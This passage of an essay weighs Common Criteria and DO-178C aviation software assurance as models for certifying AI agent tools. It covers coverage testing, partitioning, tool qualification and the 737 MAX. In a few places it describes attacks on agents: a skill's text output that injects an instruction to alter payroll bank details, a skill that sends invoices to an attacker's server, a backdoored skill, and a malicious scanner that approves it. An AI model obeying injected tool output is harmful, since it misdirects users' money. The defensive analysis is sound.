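These cases can't show how often certified products fail, because researchers tend to choose prominent targets and publish their successes. Janovsky and colleagues looked for a broader pattern in 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates. (Some of them had also worked on ROCA and Minerva.)

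The researchers' software compared certificate titles with product names in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known flaws. It accepted a match if the vendor was identical, the main version numbers agreed and the rest of the name was similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

The software linked 362 certificates to at least one vulnerability each, for a total of 3,114 different vulnerabilities. This is probably an undercount, because the software used a strict threshold to avoid false matches and so missed some real ones, and because many flaws never enter the database. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The most common types, such as memory errors and poor input checking, were much the same as in open-source software. In one case,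 a developer took three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that were already public when the certificate was issued.

Janovsky and colleagues then tested whether products certified under stricter requirements had fewer or milder vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 if two rankings are unrelated and −1 if one rises whenever the other falls. They measured severity as the average score of a product's vulnerabilities on a standard ten-point scale.

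| What the evaluation graded | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL as a whole | −0.02* | −0.28 |
| Which items the developer keeps under version control | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| How well the developer controls versions | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Search for vulnerabilities (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Coverage of the developer's tests | −0.03* | −0.33 |
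| Evaluator's own testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Description of the product's interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Statement of security objectives | −0.07 | −0.14* |
| Statement of security requirements | −0.07 | −0.12* |
| Procedures for fixing flaws | 0.06* | 0.14* |

*Not a statistically significant negative correlation at the 1% level.

Stricter evaluation had almost no relationship with the number of vulnerabilities, and the researchers detected none for the EAL itself. The relationship with severity was clearer, but a correlation of −0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the rankings, so Janovsky and colleagues are generous in calling it strong. The correlation also rests on far fewer products than the full collection, because a product with no known vulnerabilities has no average severity. The reported p-values imply a sample of around 200 certificates.

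Good version control was linked to milder flaws at least as strongly as the search for vulnerabilities was. Perhaps careful record-keeping is a sign of a careful developer. But each EAL raises many requirements together, so these correlations can't show which requirement, if any, makes flaws milder.

Selection effects make the results harder still to interpret. Researchers spend more time on popular products, so an obscure product with a high level may have no known flaws because nobody has looked for them. Attention could also lower a product's average severity score, since intense scrutiny tends to uncover many minor flaws. Flaws that attackers can exploit over a network usually score higher, so a firewall may do worse than a program with no network access, whatever their levels. Because the United States stopped using EALs in 2013, a product's level also partly reflects when and where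 it was certified.

Janovsky and colleagues avoided one distortion by leaving smart cards out of the analysis. Smart-card companies seldom report flaws to the database, which linked certified cards to only two, ROCA and a flaw in the chip family used in Google's Titan security key. Including the cards would therefore have made high assurance levels look very safe. But without them, the correlations don't cover the kind of product in which ROCA, Minerva and EUCLEAK occurred. The researchers say that the proportion of products with known vulnerabilities is uniform across the remaining categories. This makes product type a less likely explanation for the results on the number of vulnerabilities, but it could still explain the results on severity.

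They also counted flaws anywhere in a product, including parts outside the evaluation boundary. They argue that this matches what users expect of a certified product. That is reasonable, but it also means blaming evaluators for flaws in parts they never examined.

The last row of the table suggests that reporting habits affect the data. Products whose developers had stricter procedures for fixing flaws had slightly more known vulnerabilities, and more severe ones. Janovsky and colleagues report no positive associations, but they tested only for negative ones. Their p-value of 0.994 for the number of vulnerabilities would be about 0.006 in a test for a positive association. Procedures for fixing flaws are unlikely to create them, and more probably, developers with such procedures also disclose more of what they find. A marketplace that ranked agent tools by their known vulnerabilities could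 therefore penalize the developers who report them.

### Nine ways an evaluation goes wrong

Correlations give little idea of what happens inside a laboratory. Patel's taxonomy sorts the problems into nine classes, roughly in the order in which an evaluation proceeds:

1. The developer draws the boundary too widely to produce evidence for everything inside it, or too narrowly to cover what customers use.
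2. The product lacks something that its Protection Profile requires, such as local storage for audit records.
3. The product doesn't do what its Security Target claims, often because someone copied the claim from an older product.
4. The records don't support the verdict. If a device refuses a wrong password over an encrypted connection, for example, the recorded traffic shows that the connection closed but not why.
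5. The developer makes exact claims about cryptography that came from another company's library or chip.
6. Evaluators test the parts that are easy to reach more thoroughly than the rest, and they rarely test how functions interact.
7. Buyers mistake a limited search for vulnerabilities for an all-out attack.
8. The manual doesn't lead to the certified configuration, or a restart undoes it.
9. The product or its settings change after certification.

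ROCA and the payment terminal belong to the seventh class, and the narrow boundary around the Athena card belongs to the first. Several of the other classes mostly cause delays. When a tester discovers that a product lacks a required function, the evaluation has worked as intended, even if the developer's schedule slips.

The taxonomy's firsthand material comes from Patel's work at a single laboratory after the American scheme had given up EALs, so it can't show whether a deeper evaluation would have caught more. Patel makes no claim about how common each class is. The seventh class matters most for the cases above, but it is also the furthest from Patel's own work and relies on published accounts, including those of ROCA and the payment terminals. It helps explain these failures but is not independent evidence about them.

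Patel's main conclusion is that developers could prevent seven of the nine classes. This result partly reflects how the failures were selected, because one criterion for including a failure was that a product team could have prevented it.

### What evaluations catch before release

A list of known failures omits the many flaws that laboratories catch before release, so defenders of certification can argue that it understates the benefits. Patel's account gives this argument some support. Routine tests expose products that accept obsolete protocols or broken digital certificates. The search for known vulnerabilities also reliably finds simple flaws and those inherited from other software, provided that the developer honestly lists the product's components. But a failed test doesn't always lead to a safer product, because the developer can sometimes amend the Security Target instead of fixing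 the product.

People who have broken certified products still see some value in certification. Infineon offered Roche a chip with the corrected library to test, but Roche left the check to the evaluation laboratory, which would have the source code. Roche also strongly recommends that people keep using vulnerable devices rather than switch to products without a secure chip. A YubiKey still protects against phishing, and the EUCLEAK attack requires physical access, expensive equipment and technical skill.

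Certifiers also help to check repairs. STMicroelectronics' *Information on ECDSA signature generation* reports that its corrected firmware passed another evaluation, and Moghimi and colleagues confirmed that an updated chip resisted their attack. Infineon worked with the German certification body on its repair for ROCA. They evidently didn't examine the rest of the library closely enough, because the flaw behind EUCLEAK remained there for another seven years.

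This evidence does not show how many flaws certification prevents, because laboratories, which developers pay, keep their findings confidential, and Janovsky and colleagues had no comparable group of uncertified products. Janovsky and colleagues recommend that laboratories automate at least some of their tests and publish the results. A scheme for agent tools could do this from the start. It could also publish how many tools had to be changed before certification and what was wrong with them.

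## How DO-178C sets rigor by the consequence of failure

DO-178C bases the rigor required of the developer on how much harm the software could do if it failed. An Evaluation Assurance Level doesn't depend on that harm, so a firewall can have the same EAL4 certificate whether it protects a hospital or a bicycle shop.

RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed DO-178C in 2011. It replaced DO-178B, which dated from 1992 and used the same levels. Manufacturers don't have to follow DO-178C, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, accepts it as one way to show that software complies with the regulations (FAA, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

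### From a failure to a software level

Engineers assess the safety of the whole aircraft before they decide how to develop its software. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) advises them to look for ways the airplane's functions, systems and individual pieces of equipment could fail. They work out what each failure would do to the aircraft, crew and passengers, and assign the failure to one of five classes. The worst failure that a piece of software could cause or contribute to determines the software's level.

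| Level | Class of failure | Typical effect | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
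| C | Major | Much more work for the crew, discomfort or minor injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | Slightly more work, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 | No set share of the code |
| E | No effect | None on safety or on the crew's work | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, gives flight control software as a typical example of level A. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) puts passenger entertainment at level E. The level depends on what the code is used for, so the same drawing routine could be level E in a seat-back screen and much higher in a cockpit display. A developer who chooses level E must justify it to the regulator.

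DO-178C grades the development process because software has no failure rate in the sense that hardware does. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will wear out, but a software error is in every copy from the first flight and appears whenever the conditions that trigger it arise.

An objective is a result that the developer must demonstrate, such as source code that agrees with the requirements. DO-178C mostly leaves the method to the developer. The largest step is from level D to level C, which adds 36 objectives. *Beyond Tradition* (2023) counts 9 verification objectives at level D, 34 at C, 41 at B and 43 at A, so every objective added above level C is about checking the software. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires an independent check for 12 more.

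At level D, the regulator treats the software largely as a closed box. The developer shows what the software should do and tests whether it does, but the source code is part of the data that define the approved design only from level C upward.

Independence means that someone other than the person who did the work checks it. This reduces the chance that one misunderstanding will affect both the work and the check, according to *Criteria for accepting alternative standards* (2023), a joint report by the European and American regulators, EASA and FAA. The checker can be a colleague, whereas Common Criteria requires an outside laboratory. The regulators apply the same reasoning to software tools, so a language model that wrote a skill and then tested it wouldn't count as independent.

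There is little evidence about how much the extra work improves the software. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) found no public data on the defect rate at level A, or on differences between the levels. It cites a report in which automated analysis found no significant difference between level A and level B code. Levels A and B have nearly the same objectives, so that comparison is weak evidence about the much larger step from D to C.

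### Tracing requirements to code and tests

DO-178C requires developers to record how each requirement is connected to the code and the tests. Suppose a developer did this for an agent tool that pays bills:

```
Owner's need    N1  The tool pays only the bills its owner wants to pay.

Requirement     R1  Pay if the amount is within the limit AND
                    (the payee is known OR a human has approved).

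Code            may_pay(), lines 12 to 14

Tests           T1, T2, T3, T4
```

A reviewer should be able to follow these links from R1 down to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and from any piece of code back up to a requirement. Zietsman (2026) points out in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code without a requirement counts against the developer even if it works correctly.

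Tracing code back to requirements would be especially useful for agent tools. In the invoice-stealing skill described earlier, the lines of `total.py` that send invoices to a stranger's server don't correspond to any requirement. A reviewer who had to match every line to a requirement would notice them.

A dishonest developer could get around this by adding a requirement to "keep a remote backup of every invoice", which would make the theft traceable to a requirement. Even at level D, EASA and FAA expect the people responsible for the whole system and its safety assessment to agree to any function the developer adds, but nobody has that role on a skill marketplace.

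Traceability also works poorly for SKILL.md, because a model's behavior doesn't follow from an English sentence the way a program's behavior follows from its code. Zietsman proposes a looser version for instruction files, in which the file's author links each rule to a way to check whether the agent obeyed it.

### Coverage and the payment rule

Developers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. If some code never ran, they must explain why it is there, remove it or add the missing test. Here is the code for the payment rule:

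```
allowed = False
if within_limit and (known_payee or human_approved):
    allowed = True
```

Level C requires statement coverage, so the tests must run every line. A single test with a known payee and an amount within the limit does this.

Level B requires decision coverage, so the tests must also make the whole expression after `if` evaluate to false. A second test, with an amount over the limit, is enough. Neither test shows whether human approval affects the result.

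Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, usually shortened to MC/DC. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. The payment rule has three conditions, which can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Within limit? | Known payee? | Human approval? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Yes | Yes | No | Pay |
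| T2 | Yes | No | Yes | Pay |
| T3 | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| T4 | No | No | Yes | Refuse |

Each condition has a pair of tests that isolates it:

- **Known payee:** T1 and T3 differ only in whether the payee is known, and the result changes from pay to refuse.
- **Human approval:** T2 and T3 differ only in whether a human has approved the payment, and the result again changes.
- **Limit:** T2 and T4 differ only in whether the amount is within the limit. The tool refuses the larger payment even though a human has approved it.

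The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. A rule with ten separate conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough for MC/DC.

Even MC/DC can miss a serious error. If the programmer forgets the brackets, the rule becomes "(within limit AND known payee) OR human approval", because Python, used in this example, evaluates `and` before `or`. A human could then approve a payment of any size. T4 catches this mistake because the faulty code pays when it should refuse.

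But a developer could replace T4 with a test in which the amount is over the limit, the payee is known and nobody has approved the payment. This test forms a pair with T1 that isolates the limit, so the new set also satisfies MC/DC. The faulty code passes all four of these tests with 100% coverage, so coverage can expose gaps in a set of tests but can't prove that the code is right.

Coverage would catch some malicious code. A backdoor that waits for a particular date would probably appear in the report as lines that no test had run. But the backdoor in the two prediction-market skills on ClawHub opened during normal use, so ordinary tests of the search function could have run it, which would have marked it as covered.

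### Sharing a computer

Aircraft computers often run several programs at different levels. If a level D program could overwrite a level A program's memory or use up its processor time, a minor error could have catastrophic effects. The developer would then have to bring the level D program up to level A.

Partitioning avoids this expense by giving each program its own area of memory, a guaranteed share of processor time and controlled access to devices, so that a fault in one program can't disturb another. The partitioning mechanism must be as trustworthy as the most critical program it protects. EASA and the FAA apply this principle to software that airlines may modify after certification. The modifiable part needn't go through a rigorous process, but whatever protects the rest of the system from it must meet at least the level of the software it protects.

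For agent tools, the runtime would have to provide the partitions. It could run a poetry skill in a container with no access to the network or to the files of a payroll skill on the same machine. The poetry skill could then be assessed at a low tier, provided that the container met a high one. This would concentrate the rigorous examination on one runtime instead of thousands of skills.

The weak point is the language model that both skills share. On an aircraft, engineers analyze what data passes between programs and what each item could affect. A poetry skill returns free text to the model's context, and that text could include an instruction to change an employee's bank account. The payroll could then be wrong even if the container worked perfectly. To separate the two skills properly, the runtime would need to keep the poetry skill's output out of the model context used for the payroll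 task.

### Tools that insert errors and tools that miss them

In aviation, a "tool" is a program that helps people develop or check software, such as a compiler or a test runner. It usually doesn't run on the aircraft. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, explains how to qualify a tool, which means showing that developers can rely on it. They don't need to qualify a tool if they check its output by other means.

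How much evidence a tool needs depends on the software level and on what the tool could do wrong. The FAA's 2017 guidance gives five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

| Level of the aircraft software | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and developers skip other work because of it | Tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
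| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that generates flight code belongs in the first of the three tool columns, because a fault in it can put an error directly into the aircraft. A program that compares test results with the expected ones belongs in the last, because a fault in it does harm only when the flight code also contains an error that the program should have caught. The middle column covers tools such as a code analyzer that developers trust enough to drop some of their other tests.

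A similar distinction could help grade agent tools. A skill that enters salaries in a payroll system can insert an error, while one that checks the entries can only miss one. If the company replaces its accountant's payroll review with the checking skill, that skill needs stronger evidence than before, even though its code is the same.

A reviewing skill that runs with the user's full access can change the payroll as well as read it, so the lower grade would be justified only if the runtime enforced read-only access. The lower grade also assumes that two separate faults are unlikely to coincide, but an attacker can make them coincide by publishing both a malicious skill and a scanner that approves it.

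### Components for aircraft the developer has never seen

Like the developer of a general-purpose skill, a company that sells an operating system or communications library to many aviation equipment manufacturers may not know what each will use it for. Until 2004 the FAA had no procedure for directly reusing evidence about such a component, accepted in one company's project, in another company's project.

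The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which is still in force, divides the work between a component's developer and the "integrator", the manufacturer that builds the component into a larger system. The developer states the component's software level, intended use and limitations. For every DO-178B objective, the developer also states how much work is complete, which assumptions it depends on and what remains for the integrator to do.

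A skill could come with a similar statement. Here is part of one for Tidy Columns, an imaginary skill that sorts lists and lays them out as tables:

| Claim | Credit | Assumption | Work left for the integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each row stays together when the skill sorts a list | Full | The list has fewer than 10,000 rows | None, if the assumption holds |
| The skill sends nothing over the network | Partial | The runtime can block network access | Turn on the block and test it |
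| A wrong table can't cause serious harm | None | None | Find out what the agent will do with the table |

The skill's author can't complete the last row. The FAA likewise warns that a component is unlikely to satisfy every objective by itself. Its developer usually can't trace the component's requirements to those of an unknown aircraft, or test timing, memory use and partitioning on the final hardware. The integrator has to do that work and confirm that the developer's assumptions are true.

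The FAA issues an acceptance letter for a component only after approving a product that uses it, and acceptance in one project doesn't count as approval in the next. Later integrators can reuse the evidence, but they must reassess safety in their own systems. They must also deal with functions they don't need, which could cause trouble if activated by accident.

The developer keeps a list of everyone who uses the component and shares reports of problems found in service. Source code can stay confidential between the companies, for example in escrow, but the regulator must be able to inspect it. A similar arrangement might suit the operator of a remote MCP server who won't publish its code.

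The first project to use a component under this method will probably need extra resources, and the savings come later, if at all. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reported that companies were still weighing the expense against uncertain benefits. A free skill may never earn enough to pay for the first assessment, although a widely used library for skills might.

### Accidents and attackers

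*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* observes that under both Common Criteria and DO-178C, the vendor produces evidence and evaluators check it. The main difference is what the evidence must protect against.

Common Criteria asks how capable an attacker would have to be to defeat the product. DO-178C is mainly about honest mistakes, so its methods work best when nobody is trying to trigger an error. In the payment rule without brackets, the mistake causes harm by accident only when someone approves an amount over the limit. An attacker who knew about it would send a huge invoice and trick a human into approving it. (Aviation does address cybersecurity, but largely through a separate process that software developers must coordinate with.)

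Like Common Criteria, DO-178C relies mostly on evidence from the developer, which a malicious publisher could fake. But aviation regulators can at least identify the developer and inspect its records.

Under DO-178C, an aircraft manufacturer knows which computer will run the software, what it will control and how the crew can respond if it fails, whereas a Common Criteria laboratory has to rely on the environment assumed in the Security Target. Agent tools face attackers, and their uses are also largely unknown.

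### Who decides how much a skill matters

Suppose a bug in the Tidy Columns skill makes it sort the names in lists of more than 500 rows but leave the second column in its old order. A poetry editor who uses it to index an anthology gets the wrong page number beside most poems, which is embarrassing but easy to correct. A company that uses the same code with the same permissions for payroll pays most employees someone else's salary.

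The skill's author can't choose the right level without knowing about either customer. Preparing for the worst imaginable use would put nearly every text-handling skill at the highest level, and few volunteers would try to meet its 71 objectives for a program that sorts lists. If the author prepared for the most likely use instead, the payroll company would get too little assurance. An author who wants to avoid work also has a reason to claim that the skill is only for trivial uses.

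A marketplace could set levels by category, but "formatting" would cover skills used on both the anthology and the payroll. Users know more than the marketplace about what they will use a skill for, yet they may install Tidy Columns for poems and give their agent the payroll six months later. The agent may then select the skill without asking, and nobody would reconsider the skill's level.

The runtime is better placed because it can monitor which actions the agent attempts. It could require little assurance for displaying a table and much more for sending money. But a rule based only on each skill's permissions would miss Tidy Columns, which needs no payment permission because it only returns text and another tool sends the money. The runtime would have to trace the amounts back to Tidy Columns, which is difficult once a model has read and rewritten them. A more cautious rule could instead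 treat every tool whose output the model has read as a possible source of the payment.

When existing software is considered for a new job, the FAA compares the level it was built to with the level the job requires. Level B software is acceptable for jobs at level B, C or D, but the developer must upgrade it for level A. Similarly, a skill's label could report the tier its evidence supports, and whoever deploys the skill could decide which tier the task requires, so the skill's author would no longer have to predict every use.

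The payroll company could act as an integrator and ask what would happen if the table were wrong. It could then either find a better-tested skill or have a separate program compare each payment with the employee's contract. The second option may be cheaper, and it would also catch errors from other sources. The company would still have to decide what counts as serious, since agent tools have no agreed equivalent of aviation's failure classes. A $500 payment error might be minor for the company but major for an employee with rent to pay.

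Individual users rarely have anyone to do this work. The company that makes the runtime could set default requirements for actions such as payments and deletions, which would cover many dangerous cases. It couldn't set them for a table that the user reads and acts on outside the runtime, because the software couldn't detect whether the numbers were page references or doses of medicine.

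## Failures of approved aviation software

Passenger aircraft rely heavily on software, yet investigators rarely blame it for a crash. Levy and Perl (2026), who want regulators to certify AI systems on the model of aviation, give DO-178 much of the credit in *Bounding the Black Box*. They write that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under the standard. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, said nearly the same about passenger flights. So did *The Efficacy of DO-178B* in 2014, when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service.

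The claim excludes military aircraft and flights that landed with injured passengers. Rushby counts one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents that involved software. The claim also depends on what "failure" means. If software fails only when it departs from its requirements, a crash in which the software met its requirements does not count as a software failure.

In 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw. Its computers blocked the wing spoilers and reverse thrust for about nine seconds because the landing didn't meet their criteria for being on the ground. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* cites Warsaw as a case in which the software correctly implemented unsafe requirements, and reports that most incidents in a published compendium fit this description.

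Rushby traces essentially all failures of flight software to bad requirements, and none to programming errors. The evidence is incident reports and anecdotes, because the companies don't publish their internal data. If Rushby is right, DO-178 does well at its main task of checking that the code matches the requirements, and the weak point is the earlier step in which engineers turn the needs of the whole aircraft into requirements for its software.

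### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and a sensor indicated a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still indicated a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

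On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS acted on the false reading more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after its left sensor read about 59 degrees too high. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the middle of five failure classes. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the American accident investigation board, Boeing based this classification on flight simulator tests in which it moved the tail as MCAS would and observed how pilots coped. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem, counter it at once and, if it continued, follow a memorized procedure for switching off the motor that moves the tail.

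Boeing tested in a simulator how pilots responded to a moving tail, but did not simulate the false reading that moved it in both accidents. That reading also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning of an imminent stall, which shakes the control column. The pilots in the simulator faced none of these distractions. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to slower flight, had pilots assess it again in the simulator, and kept the same classification.

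Boeing's assumption had some basis. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the trim motor and landed safely, but only after several nose-down movements. The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) argues that the failure should have been classed as "hazardous", a more serious category. On earlier Boeing aircraft, pilots could stop a runaway tail by pulling back on the control column. On the MAX, this didn't stop MCAS, so pilots also had to use the trim switches within the same three seconds.

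Software whose failure would be classed as "major" must meet at least level C, although other functions on the same computer may have required a higher level. The extra testing required at level A would probably not have prevented the crashes. A level A test of MCAS would set the flaps up, the autopilot off and the sensor reading high, then check that the tail moved. MCAS would pass, and the test would cover every condition in the rule, because the requirement did not include checking whether the sensor reading was correct.

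A more serious classification could have helped by changing the aircraft's design. As Rushby explains, regulators accept a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a hazardous one only once in 10 million, and no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing would have struggled to meet either of the stricter rules with a function that relied on one sensor. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) lists the single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated MCAS commands as the second.

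Boeing and its suppliers wrote the safety assessments, and the FAA's job was to review and accept them. Boeing employees acting for the FAA also did some of the certification work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, examined this arrangement in 2019. AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) describes the panel's finding that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's proposals properly. The panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees doing certification work.

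The panel put part of the blame on Boeing, which it found had not adequately briefed officials about MCAS, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). AVweb's *Review Panel* adds that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function during certification, and that the panel wanted to improve the existing system rather than replace it. The NTSB was worried that the process behind the original assessment was still in use for other aircraft.

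These inquiries don't refute the claim about DO-178, since MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do. But they show that the claim offers passengers little comfort, because software that correctly performs the wrong task can also cause a crash.

A tier for agent tools could easily depend on the same kind of assumption. Suppose a marketplace puts a bill-paying skill in a low tier because a human approves every payment. In testing, an attentive volunteer might reject a single false invoice, but a real user might approve the same invoice when it is the fortieth request of the day, among warnings about expired passwords and full disks. The skill would still have met a requirement to pay when a human has approved.

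### Three faults that didn't bring down an aircraft

Flight control software has injured passengers without causing a crash. In October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330, suddenly pitched down while cruising toward Perth. The movement injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 final report.

One of the aircraft's three air data units had begun sending brief, false spikes in its readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. When the flight control computers detected a spike, they ignored it and used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second spike was present at the end of that time, they accepted it as real. The designers had not planned for two spikes at that interval. The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this weakness had made an A330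 or A340 pitch down. Airbus redesigned the algorithm.

Boeing found a different sort of fault in the 787 before it caused harm. In a 2015 airworthiness directive, the FAA warned that a software counter in the aircraft's generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. If the four main units had been switched on at the same time, they would all shut down their generators at once, and the aircraft could lose all alternating-current power, even in flight. The FAA told airlines to switch the power off and on at least every 120 days until a software fix was ready.

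The directive doesn't give a cause, but the figure of 248 days may be explained by a counter running out. A common type of counter can hold numbers up to about 2.1 billion, so one that counted hundredths of a second would run out after 248.6 days. This looks more like a programming error than a bad requirement, so Rushby's rule, which predates the directive, may have exceptions. Having four units would normally protect the aircraft against the loss of one, but all four ran the same software and so had the same error.

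The third case followed a software update. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without any command from the pilots. It diverted to Tampa, where several passengers went to hospital. On November 28, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls, and that about 6,000 A320-family aircraft might be affected. Europe's regulator, EASA, issued an emergency directive the same day. For most aircraft, the fix was to restore the previous software version in one type of flight control computer, which took a few hours. Within days, airlines had modified nearly all the affected aircraft.

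Airbus says a physical disturbance triggered the failure, but the earlier software evidently handled such disturbances better. The newer version had also been approved.

None of these three faults counts against the no-crash claim, and the speed of the A320 recall reflects well on aviation. The manufacturer knew which aircraft had the affected version, and a regulator could ground them until they were fixed. If a popular skill had a similar fault, its publisher might have no list of users and no authority to stop them from using it.

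### The dispute over the C-130J

Accidents are too rare to show whether level A software has fewer faults than level B software. The best-known direct comparison comes from the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft with civil certification. Britain had ordered the aircraft, and its defense ministry had an outside party assess the safety-critical software systems on board because there were so many of them (Granville and Harrison, 1998).

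The assessors used static analysis, which examines code without running it. They looked for variables that the program could read before giving them a value, worked out which inputs could affect each output, and compared the behavior of each path through the code with its specification.

Static analysis can find errors that tests miss. *Correctness By Construction* (Amey, 2002) describes a function from the aircraft's development that decided whether an alert should ring a bell in the cockpit. For one kind of alert, the function never set its answer and returned whatever was in the computer's memory. This usually meant "ring", which was correct, so the tests usually passed. A week of testing failed to locate the error, but static analysis found it in 20 minutes. A coverage report would not have revealed the error, because the tests did run the faulty path.

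Andy German of QinetiQ, a British defense company, published results from this kind of work in *CrossTalk* (volume 16, number 11, 2003). The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines. Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK* gives a figure of about 200,000 lines for the software in the C-130J's mission computers and their backups alone. German reports one anomaly for every two lines in the worst program, which was written in C, and one for every 250 lines in code written in SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada designed for static analysis. Only about 1% of the anomalies had implications for safety.

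German found no significant difference between level A and level B code. Code at both levels included "surprising amounts" that could never run. Amey, who worked for Praxis, also reports no significant difference, and says the analysis found significant, potentially safety-critical errors in level A code. German and Amey both conclude that the extra test coverage required at level A may not achieve much.

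Praxis sold SPARK, so it stood to gain from these results, and its summary doesn't quite match German's figures. Amey says that SPARK code had a tenth of the errors of ordinary Ada, which had a tenth of the errors of C. In German's table, SPARK averages 4 anomalies per thousand lines and Ada 25, while the averages for C range from 26 to 167. SPARK still has far fewer anomalies, but the averages for C are between 6 and 42 times SPARK's, not the 100 times that Amey's summary implies.

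Dewi Daniels, who wrote *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, had led one of the teams that analyzed the C-130J. In the mailing-list discussion *Thorough Test Suite?*, Daniels (2019) objected that most of the code had not yet been through DO-178B verification. The analysts had started before testing was complete because the schedule was tight. They also counted everything they found, from potentially catastrophic errors to spelling mistakes in documents.

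Daniels had personally analyzed the program with the worst figure in German's table. A single contractor had written it for a supplier with no experience of safety-critical software, and its code matched neither the design nor the requirements. The engineer responsible for approving the software rejected it, and Lockheed bought a replacement from another company.

Others on the list took the objection seriously. Thomas (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, said the article had misled him and asked whether it should be withdrawn. He had just cited the analysis as evidence that even level A testing can leave many defects. Chapman (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, had also worked on the aircraft's software, and he asked whether all of the code was untested or only the part Daniels had seen. Daniels replied that two companies, Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems, had each analyzed about half. Some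 of the software might have been fully verified, but most of it had not been.

This contradicts Amey, who says that the code Aerosystems examined had already been cleared to level A. Perhaps both accounts are partly right, and Aerosystems examined some of its half later than Lloyd's Register did. Daniels was there, but he was writing more than 20 years later, and his account had become more definite over time. In *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats* (2014), he said only that testing was unfinished "in many cases". Earlier that year, in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, he had cited German's comparison without any such warning. Daniels reports no reply from German.

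If Daniels is right, the comparison is very weak evidence about the levels, because code that had not yet gone through level A's stricter tests and independent checks would look much like level B code, however well those steps work. The finding is more serious if Amey is right, since level A software would then have contained dangerous errors even after approval. Even then, the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that the levels are equally good.

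Raw counts of anomalies are a poor measure. *Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026) describes a recent analysis of a widely used industrial control system. The tool reported 2,462 possible defects, or about 15 per thousand lines. Reviewers found that 8 were significant, or 0.07 per thousand lines. German's figures are presumably less inflated, since people had done much of the analysis, but a count that includes spelling mistakes is still hard to interpret.

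The comparison between languages included only one SPARK program. Daniels, who once helped to develop SPARK's checking tool, accepts that this program had the fewest defects, but Ellims (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, wondered whether its programmers were simply better. The same doubt would apply to a comparison of tiers for agent tools, because a careful developer is more likely to apply for a high tier and might have written a good skill anyway.

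### Why the record can't be credited to the levels

Software developed to a higher level may well have fewer faults, since more checking should find more errors, but without public data nobody outside the industry can say how many fewer. Aviation's good safety record doesn't show this either, because it reflects the whole of aviation and not only its software.

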